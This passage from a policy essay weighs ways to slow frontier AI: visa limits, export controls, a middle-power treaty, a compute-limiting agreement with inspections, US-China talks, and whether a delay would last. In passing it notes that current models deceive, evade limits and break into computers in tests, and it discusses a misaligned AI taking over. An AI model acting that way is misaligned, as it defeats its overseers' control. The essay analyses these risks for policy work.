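Visa limits would take longer to have an effect because they reduce hiring without removing existing staff. The AI Futures Model assumes that the research workforce has recently doubled about once a year. At that rate, a developer that could hire nobody for a year would end it with half the staff it would otherwise have had. By then, its research effort would be 10% to 27% lower than it would have been. The shortfall would build up gradually, however, and few visa rules would stop hiring altogether.

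The table could understate the effect of a very deep cut in staff. The first two estimates are based on how much *extra* labour would help, and extra coders add little when chips are the bottleneck. If a developer lost most of its staff, it would have too few people to plan experiments and interpret the results, so chips would sit idle, and each further departure would slow progress more than the last.

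### Why a few people may matter more than the headcount suggests

Treating all staff as interchangeable also understates the importance of exceptional researchers. Choosing the right experiment can save a great deal of compute, and a hundred average researchers may not be able to replace one who chooses experiments unusually well.

Suppose a few senior researchers leave and their replacements choose worse experiments, wasting a quarter of the experiment compute. Research effort would fall to 0.75^0.4, or 89%, of its former level. That is about the same reduction as losing half the coders under the lowest estimate in the table. The one-quarter figure is invented, but the example shows how losing a few people can have a large effect when they direct the use of so many chips.

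The careers of researchers who returned to China suggest that such people exist. Of the ten Sheehan and Zhuang found there, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. China had other strong developers, and someone else might have built a similar company, so it's impossible to say how much Chinese AI would have lost if Yang had stayed in the United States.

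Restricting a few hundred people might therefore slow a developer more than a much larger limit on ordinary hiring. But a government would struggle to choose the right people in advance, and those people could most easily find work elsewhere.

### Researchers who go elsewhere

If the US refuses a researcher a visa, an American developer can still employ them in another country and let them run experiments on American chips over a network. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London. With that arrangement, refusing visas would slow the frontier only by making it harder for colleagues to work together. An order like the one in June 2026 would be harder to avoid, because it applied to foreigners wherever they were.

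Researchers could also join a foreign developer. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, an older survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities, found that 83% had stayed to work in the United States. Britain was the foreign country they had most often considered for their doctorate, and only those born in China had considered China. The answers about other countries concern study rather than jobs, and Chinese AI companies were much weaker then, so the survey may understate how many people would choose China today.

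The effect on the frontier would depend on how many chips these researchers had in their new jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They think most other states can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A gifted researcher who left OpenAI for a laboratory with few chips would contribute less to frontier models, and progress would slow a little. The same might be true of a researcher who joined a Chinese company, since chips are scarce there too.

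But a researcher who moved from an American developer to a Chinese one would also bring knowledge of which methods had worked and which had failed. That could help China catch up and so undermine other attempts to slow AI. In the earlier example of a cut that halved only American progress, China's seven-month lag limited the delay to seven months. If researchers who had moved to China had shortened that lag to five months, the delay would be only five months.

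China's travel restrictions can also shift progress from the US to China, by keeping researchers in China who might otherwise have joined American companies. This would slow American developers slightly and speed up Chinese ones slightly, and the world's best model might arrive at nearly the same time as it would have without the restrictions. Restricting where researchers work is therefore a poor way to delay the world frontier, unless most of them end up somewhere without many chips or leave the field.

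### AI as a substitute for staff

Developers may also depend less on people as AI does more of the research. OpenAI estimates that its agents already complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. A developer that lost some staff could therefore give agents many tasks it would otherwise have given to junior researchers.

Losing nearly half of its researchers would still slow OpenAI, because its present pace already includes the agents' contribution. To replace those people, it would have to run more agents or get more out of the ones it has. Running more agents would take compute away from experiments or customers. OpenAI would also have fewer people to check the agents' work.

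AI also seems to replace routine coding more easily than work that requires judgement, where METR found models weaker. For now, automation may therefore make most employees easier to replace while making the few with excellent judgement more valuable, because each of them can direct much more work. A restriction aimed at those few could become more effective until AI can make the same decisions.

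The claims about productivity come mainly from the companies that sell the agents. OpenAI's researchers were guessing what they would give up, and Anthropic's were judging their own output. METR's estimate is more independent, but it measures how fast the models improved, so it can't show how well Anthropic would have managed with fewer people. The randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be a better test if it reduced staff on some teams but left their compute and agents unchanged.

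As agents improve, barring researchers from using them could matter almost as much as barring the researchers from the company. OpenAI's survey implies that taking away a team's best agents would hurt it about as much as taking away 40% of its people. The Chinese-educated share at US organisations was 38% in 2022. If the survey result held for each person, denying the best agents to that share of a developer's staff would hurt about as much as losing 15% of all staff (0.38 × 0.4). The restrictions on Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026 were probably milder, because those employees could still use its older models.

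## Could other countries, or a treaty, restrict both the United States and China?

Restricting one country mostly changes which country leads, so delaying the world's best model for long requires restricting the United States and China at the same time. Other countries could try to force both to stop, or the two could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Researchers have drafted a plan for each approach, but no government has adopted either.

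### A coalition of middle powers

A plan published in 2025 proposes that middle powers sign a binding treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. The plan doesn't depend on the United States or China joining at the start. According to the plan, middle powers have little to gain from superintelligence. They can't build it themselves. If it escaped human control, they would die with everyone else, and if it didn't, the superpower that owned it could dominate them permanently. They could ally themselves with one superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty afterwards, but the plan describes this as unlikely to pay off.

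Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and would limit imports of AI services from them. The export controls would reduce those countries' supply of chips, and the import limits would reduce their revenue for buying more. If an outside country moved on to more dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would impose it together. A superpower would then know what penalties a project would bring, and would find it harder to single out one member for retaliation.

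The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, they would only have declared their willingness, without provoking anyone or paying for sanctions too weak to matter. The population threshold is harder to meet. By rough arithmetic, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia have nearly 30% of world GDP but only about a tenth of its people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil. Indonesia and Brazil have joined an AI organisation that China launched in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

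A coalition could meet both thresholds without the countries that host ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, because neither threshold takes chip production into account. Its only leverage would then be ordinary trade. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have under 3% of the world's people but could stop most of the supply of new AI chips by themselves.

The authors hope that pressure to join would build as the coalition grew. Staying outside would become more damaging, and either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining. The last one outside would be isolated from the rest of the world, so both might decide to stop racing and join.

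In extreme cases, the plan would also let members treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to self-defence. The authors argue that superintelligence would not produce a stable balance like the one between nuclear powers, because whoever first automated AI research would keep pulling further ahead. The self-defence claim is the least convincing part of the plan. Few governments would accept that training a model resembles an armed attack. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a strike on a data centre in either country could start the kind of great-power war that the plan is meant to prevent.

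They accept that the treaty may come too late. Early on, diplomacy and trade pressure might be enough to stop a superpower. Once it believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it. That point may be close. In November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). SI, or super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

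Chip controls would also be slow to work, since frontier developers could keep growing for up to about a year by outbidding other users for existing chips. At the recent pace, time horizons would double three times in that year.

### What happened when Washington put pressure on the Dutch

The Netherlands should have leverage over a superpower if any middle power does, because it is home to ASML. Dylan tested this by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the two countries' talks from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted to stop ASML from selling its immersion DUV machines, its most advanced after EUV, to China.

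| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, then urges allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Dutch require export licences for ASML's three most advanced immersion DUV models |
| September 2023 | The Dutch issue licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024 |
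| October 2023 | The US claims control over ASML's less advanced immersion machines if they are for advanced chip production |
| January 2024 | The Dutch revoke licences for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Dutch control the less advanced machines themselves, which ends the US claim over them |
| December 2024 | The US uses the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from other countries |

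The Dutch appear to have done quite well. They took months to act, and ASML used the delay to sell as much as it could, reportedly shipping 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The United States also restricted its own equipment makers first, which one senior official publicly called a "down payment".

The interviews suggest that the Dutch had much less influence than this implies. One former US official said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, including the delay. When American officials noticed how many machines were going to China, they complained, and the Dutch revoked licences. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it had expected the controls to hurt Chinese chipmaking.

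Washington could have acted alone from the beginning. US export rules normally cover a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For the less advanced ASML machines, Washington set that share at zero. The foreign direct product rule was even stronger, and one official described it as a "pistol on the table". The former US officials said Washington had not used it sooner mainly because Biden had promised to rebuild alliances. Some also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

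They had little to fear because ASML depends so heavily on the United States. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and it gets their light sources from San Diego and some of its measuring tools from San Jose. A Dutch embargo could have hurt the United States badly, but only by ruining ASML's business. Washington could also have retaliated through finance or defence. From this Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power has to meet before a chokepoint gives it real leverage:

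1. The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can survive the leading power's retaliation for long enough.

A coalition that included the main chip countries would easily meet the first condition. It might also fear mutual damage less than the Dutch did. The Dutch wanted ASML to keep selling machines, but a coalition that wants fewer AI chips does not need ASML to prosper. If Washington retaliated by withholding light sources from ASML, it would also cut off its own supply of future chips, and could restore that supply only by making the coalition give in.

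The third condition is the main obstacle, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Washington could put pressure on them without interfering with their chip factories, and it could offer each a separate deal. The plan proposes heavy penalties for members that leave. It also argues that a government would be hard to tempt away if it believed it would lose its independence even in the best outcome of superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the coalition depend more on convincing governments of the danger than on chokepoints.

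One negotiation is not enough evidence to settle the question. The Dutch never threatened the United States, so the interviews show what American officials worried about but not how they would have responded to a real threat. Biden's commitment to allies was also one reason for the American officials' restraint, and a coalition could not count on another president to share it.

### Using the same chokepoints to get AI

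In other strategies, middle powers would use the same suppliers for nearly the opposite purpose, to secure access to advanced AI. Chatham House sets out four options. A country can make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with other middle powers, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Chatham House describes ASML as a bargaining chip and recommends that countries with such strengths trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power.

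A more aggressive version would exploit American fear of losing to China. Middle powers would supply the United States with chips and diplomatic support, and in return demand access to frontier models on the same terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would offer their help to Beijing. They would demand a slowdown only if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance. They would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to attack them, though nobody knows how they could verify that refusal. The strategy depends on a credible threat to change sides, and it is hard to imagine Japan or Taiwan carrying that out.

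Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers never to use chokepoints as threats, because this would invite a confrontation they should avoid. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money and data to build AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. Even this cooperation could bring American retaliation, such as new licence conditions on chips or pressure through defence ties. For example, Washington could obstruct Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots, because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A coalition formed to stop American AI would face much harsher retaliation than a project like Noetra.

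So far, governments have mostly chosen access over restriction. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, which had 26 signatories by November 2026. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that would tell members not to join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting aims. A coalition against superintelligence would conflict with American aims. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

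Pax Silica is not binding, and some members are leaving themselves other options. Ten of them signed a further declaration in November, and within days The Standard reported that Australia had agreed to talks with China on AI safety and Singapore was promoting practical cooperation. But a country that secures good access to American models also gains an interest in American progress, so each such deal probably makes it harder to form a coalition to restrict both the United States and China.

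### A treaty that limits training

If the coalition did force a superpower to stop, it would still need a way to check that the superpower had complied. For this, the plan suggests rules like those in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead the effort from the start. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Companies could keep running the AI models they already had.

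The draft suggests two limits on the compute used to train a model, and bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long they would take to reach each limit if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, half its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
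|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | more than 2 years |

A small group with its own chips could therefore break the monitoring rule within days, but would need about two years to train a forbidden model. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times as many operations as the treaty's upper limit would allow, and training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 nearly six times as many.

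A limit on compute alone would soon stop working because algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train a model as good as GPT-5 within the limit after 3.8 years (log 66 / log 3). With a tenfold yearly gain, it would take 1.8 years. Algorithms might improve more slowly under the treaty, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past improvements mainly helped large models. But a single discovery could bring several years of progress at once, with no warning.

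Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make frontier AI more capable or the treaty harder to check. They would exempt safe and narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that the ban is controversial, and they regret it. Unlike a visa rule, it would apply in every member country, so researchers could not escape it by moving between them.

### What inspectors would have to find

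Each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, so the treaty needs ways of finding them that do not depend on trust. Companies would have to report the chips they own. Intelligence agencies would trace past sales, look for unexplained electricity use and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could demand to see suspicious sites. New chips would be much easier to track because few factories make them.

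Finding most of the old chips would not be enough. If a government hid 10,000 H100s, or 0.05% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and ran them at the rate in the table, it could reach the treaty's upper limit in about 28 hours and match GPT-5's training compute in 11 weeks. Judging by OpenAI's campus in Abilene, the chips would need only about 12 megawatts, so they would be far easier to hide than a frontier site. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips diverted to China differ by enough to build about 130 such clusters.

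Inspectors would also need to know what the monitored chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. That distinction may be getting harder to draw, because running practice tasks for reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until someone developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

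To enforce the research ban, governments would use intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough to keep track of. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

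### Objections to the treaty

Countries outside the treaty might carry on developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. If both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. MIRI replies that a coalition could deter and detect other projects if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This is convincing as long as frontier AI needs thousands of scarce chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that it would fail if a different approach to AI needed far fewer.

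A member could also break the treaty openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that withdrew could start a large training run almost immediately. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to react. Scher and colleagues prefer to preserve the benefits of existing AI and rely on strict monitoring and enforcement. But sanctions that would deter a small country might not stop the United States or China. A coalition of middle powers could help deter them, since a superpower that withdrew would risk losing its supply of new chips.

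The biggest problem with the draft may be that AI has advanced since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that once an AI model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. By October 2026, AI was doing a good deal of that work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft would let a company keep its research agents running, and interviews with staff might not reveal what the agents were working on. A treaty signed now would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

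They propose starting with openness and confidence-building, and adding stricter rules as political support grows. They do not claim that governments are ready to sign.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limiting AI development. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He did not say whether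 the warning channel was working yet, according to *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (VOA, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only the general aims of preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must control decisions to use nuclear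 weapons.

A rule about military decisions would not slow AI development, and Bessent said it would not affect competition between the two countries. He argued that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump's position is unclear. In a speech at the Shenzhen summit, he said that the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd. Xi speaks more warmly of international cooperation, but he isn't proposing a halt either. In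 July he promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

The warning channel would fit the early, confidence-building stage that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the companies are asking for

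In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers went further than either government by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown, rather than an immediate one, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

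On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

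Amodei's waiting period would probably slow developers less than it seems to. If help from AI explains the whole 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a developer that lost all of that help for 90 days would make as much progress as it now makes in about 47 days (90 / 1.9). It would therefore lose about 43 days with each new model. The real loss should be smaller, because the developer could still use its previous model.

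Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which by the same method would set it back less than a week. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But because they are so close, a delay at Anthropic barely slows the frontier unless its rivals wait too. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to faster ones.

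Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, there were no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that large companies can afford such rules but startups cannot. Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, and one Democratic congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But three other bills, also backed by Amodei, may have the best chance of passing this year. They would tighten controls on exports of American technology such as AI chips, and lawmakers are trying to add them to a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. The three bills would restrict foreign buyers, including China, but not American developers.

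## Would the delay last, and would it make AI safer?

A limit on chips, power or researchers might end after an election or the collapse of a treaty. Developers could then recover lost time quickly by using the chips and methods that had built up in the meantime. AI researchers call this build-up an overhang. If the overhang is large enough, a two-year limit might cause almost no lasting delay.

### What builds up during a limit

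A cap on the size of training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips. Companies would keep buying chips to run experiments and serve customers, and could combine them for a huge training run once the cap ended. A halt in chip production would prevent this buildup. Under either limit, researchers may keep finding better methods, and if the rules also forbid more capable models, those methods would go unused until the rules were lifted.

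Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, provides convenient numbers for an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. The table applies these rates to limits that last two years. It assumes that anything the limit doesn't stop continues at its old rate, and that developers use everything they have as soon as the limit ends.

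| What stops for two years | Growth in effective compute meanwhile | Unused at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the size of training runs | 9x | chips worth 9x | none |
| Growth in the stock of chips | 9x | nothing | 12 months |
| Training of more capable models | none | chips and methods worth 81x | none |
| Training of more capable models, and growth in the stock of chips | none | methods worth 9x | 12 months |
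| All of these, and research on better methods | none | nothing | 24 months |

If training runs are capped, developers are a year behind schedule when the cap ends. They then train with nine times as much compute and make up the year in the few months a large run takes. If chip production is halted, they are also a year behind when the halt ends, but they have no spare chips to catch up with. Their compute starts growing again from where it stopped, so they stay a year behind.

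In practice the difference could be larger or smaller. Methods would probably improve more slowly if experiment compute stopped growing, so a production halt might delay progress by more than 12 months. Under a training cap, investors might pay for fewer chips, which would leave a smaller stockpile. The effect also depends on which stage of production a government restricts. If it banned only AI chips, TSMC could make phone chips during the ban and switch back afterwards, perhaps producing AI chips faster than before. Halting deliveries of EUV machines would leave much less spare capacity.

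A government could avoid the sudden jump by lifting a training cap gradually. If it let training runs grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, as much as it normally grows in 18 months. Developers would then take two years to catch up, which would give everyone more warning but still erase the delay.

### Why a jump could be dangerous

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted Grace's case for slowing down, first because of overhang. He argued that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could take over more easily if it came later, when there would be more chips and more efficient algorithms.

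In the example, effective compute without a limit reaches nine times its starting level after one year, when the stock of chips has tripled. Under a training cap it takes two years, by which time there are nine times as many chips as at the start. A model of the same ability would therefore arrive with three times as many chips available to run copies of it as without the cap. After a halt in chip production, there would be only a third as many as without a limit. Shah's point about chips is therefore a good argument against capping training alone, and even a reason to limit chip production. His point about algorithms applies to both limits, because methods would be three times as efficient when the model arrived as they would have been without a limit.

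Defenders of a slowdown reply that overhang is a side effect, and that critics need to show why it would outweigh the delay. That is fair, since none of the limits in the table leaves AI further ahead than it would be without them. But a sudden jump could do harm if developers learn to make a model safe mainly by finding faults in slightly weaker ones, because a developer that skipped a year's worth of intermediate models would miss those lessons. The overhang objection therefore depends on how many chips companies would stockpile under a cap, and on how well safety findings carry over from one model to the next.

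The history of older technologies is limited evidence that a delay in frontier AI would last. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. A useful discovery can therefore go unused for a decade even when no rule forbids its use. But frontier developers would know exactly which methods they were waiting to try, and they have the money to try them at once.

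### What a lead is worth

Restricting only one country can give the other time to spare, though it can't make both pause. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, calls it "burning a lead" when the leader uses that time for safety, slowing down without falling behind. The frontier is then delayed only if the leader chooses to wait.

To show when a leader would want to wait, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because the risk is 10 percentage points lower if you win and you would rather be in charge. If the rival is not rushing, rushing adds 40 points of risk. Each side therefore wants to do what the other does, whereas in an ordinary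 arms race each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other does.

Chip controls could help by making it impossible for the rival to rush. But if the leading country put the risk at 2% if it rushed and 1% if it didn't, it might well rush anyway, because it would care more about winning than about the extra risk. So how much a lead improves safety depends on how dangerous the leading country thinks AI is. Trump's talk of winning suggests that Washington would be reluctant to wait.

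Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

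The competitors in that promise include American ones, so slowing China would not be enough to trigger it while OpenAI or Google was close behind. Export controls can provide time for safety only if the leading American companies also agree to wait, or if the US government requires them to.

The US may be able to delay frontier AI on its own for longer than the earlier example suggested. In that example, China's seven-month lag capped the delay from halving American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. Following closely lets them distill American models, reuse proven methods and get the same kinds of training data more cheaply.

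As Chinese developers caught up, they would have less to copy. If they had lost all the help they get from copying by the time they drew level, the American frontier would by then be about 13.5 months behind schedule. With US progress at half speed, catching up would take 27 months instead of 14, and the possible delay would nearly double. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would erase a good part of the US lead but probably not all of it. The estimate could be well off, but it addresses how fast China would advance with nobody to follow, which the record of the export controls doesn't show.

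ChinaTalk argues that holding finished models back for safety tests would protect the American lead better. If Chinese developers gain six months by following American companies, and those companies delay releases by six months, the balance between them may hardly change. But delaying releases wouldn't slow development inside the American companies.

### How the rival might respond

A larger American lead might also make the race worse. If China believes the United States will use its lead to dominate it, China has more reason to hurry and less reason to accept limits. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan did include limits on China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian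 Express, reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment to keep Beijing from taking the lead.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that his support for export controls and his worry about a race "aren't really opposed", because he is most worried about a race between equals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a less favourable account, in which a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed into a concern about China. American policy then tried both to slow China down and to speed American companies up. If that pattern continued, the controls would create a lead that nobody intended to use to slow down and make AI safer.

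Companies face a similar problem. Anthropic wants to stay near the front so that its safety practices set an example for others. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying near the front also encourages rivals to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

The evidence on China's reaction is mixed, since China has kept talking to the United States about AI risks despite the controls. A better test would be whether China accepted limits on its own developers after the United States offered to limit American ones, but the United States has not made that offer.

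### Would development move to less careful developers?

Shah's second objection was that efforts to slow AI tend to penalise the companies that care most about safety. His example was a rule on compute for companies that say they are building general AI. Companies with safety teams would have to comply, while others could avoid the rule by claiming they were only making powerful tools.

Cutting the supply of chips is less open to this objection, because it doesn't depend on what a buyer calls its product. But scarce chips would go to whoever paid most, who may not be the most careful developer. Voluntary pauses are more vulnerable because other companies can carry on. Anthropic warns in its policy that if they did, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

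Rules that trigger a pause can also discourage developers from reporting risks honestly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the company's earlier policy, declaring a model dangerous could force it to adopt very costly protections or even stop. The company therefore had a reason not to declare a model dangerous. A government that relied on developers' own risk reports to decide when to restrict them would give them the same reason to understate risks.

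States could go further and hide whole projects. Carlsmith points to the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the convention against such weapons, partly because the convention had no effective means of verification. An AI project is harder to hide while it needs many chips. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years.

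Those dates assume that the hidden project improves its methods as fast as the whole industry did before the pause. With a tenth of the leader's experiment compute, it might manage only 40% of the leader's research effort, by the AI Futures Model's estimate. If its methods improved 40% as fast, the project would need about five and a half years to catch up. It would take longer with a smaller staff, but could take much less time with good AI agents or a lucky discovery.

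Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could keep dangerous AI from being built for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts that such limits would last for decades. This seems right if governments can find most of the chips. Displacement would be a serious problem if hidden projects had a large share of the world's compute, or if methods improved quickly without much compute.

### What people could do with the time

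Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to give risk prevention time to keep up with AI capabilities. He thinks even an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The delay would also allow longer tests before release and give governments time to set up regulators.

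Some critics argue that alignment research is unlikely to get far without powerful models to study, which is a good argument against having stopped in 2019 but a weaker one today. They point out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had little choice but to work on theory and toy experiments, and that much of that work now seems irrelevant to modern AI. Researchers starting a pause now would have models that already deceive, evade limits and break into computers in tests. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

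Safety research also needs compute, so the kind of restriction matters. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its research compute on safety. If it lost nine tenths of its chips, it would have to raise that share to 50% to continue the same work. A cap on large training runs would not affect safety experiments, but it would leave more chips unused than other restrictions would. Restrictions that are better at making the delay last may therefore do more to hinder the research that the delay is meant to help.

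Carlsmith thinks most of the extra safety work will have to come from AI systems, because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. If so, a restriction would have to leave enough chips, and capable enough models, for that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider alignment too hard for today's researchers, would instead use the time to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, and most limits on inputs seem unlikely to last that long.

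### How long it is worth waiting

Waiting also does harm if safe superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent other disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that people alive today would gain from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom overestimates the risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, while about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts civilisation's risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year.

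By this reasoning, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people face while they wait. Suppose each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk from AI. A risk of 10% would then fall by 2 percentage points in the first year and 1.6 in the second. The table shows how many years of delay would be worthwhile.

| Risk from AI at the start | If waiting costs 2.5% a year | If waiting costs 0.75% a year | If waiting costs 0.1% a year |
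|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 10% | none | 5 years | 14 years |
| 1% | none | none | 4 years |

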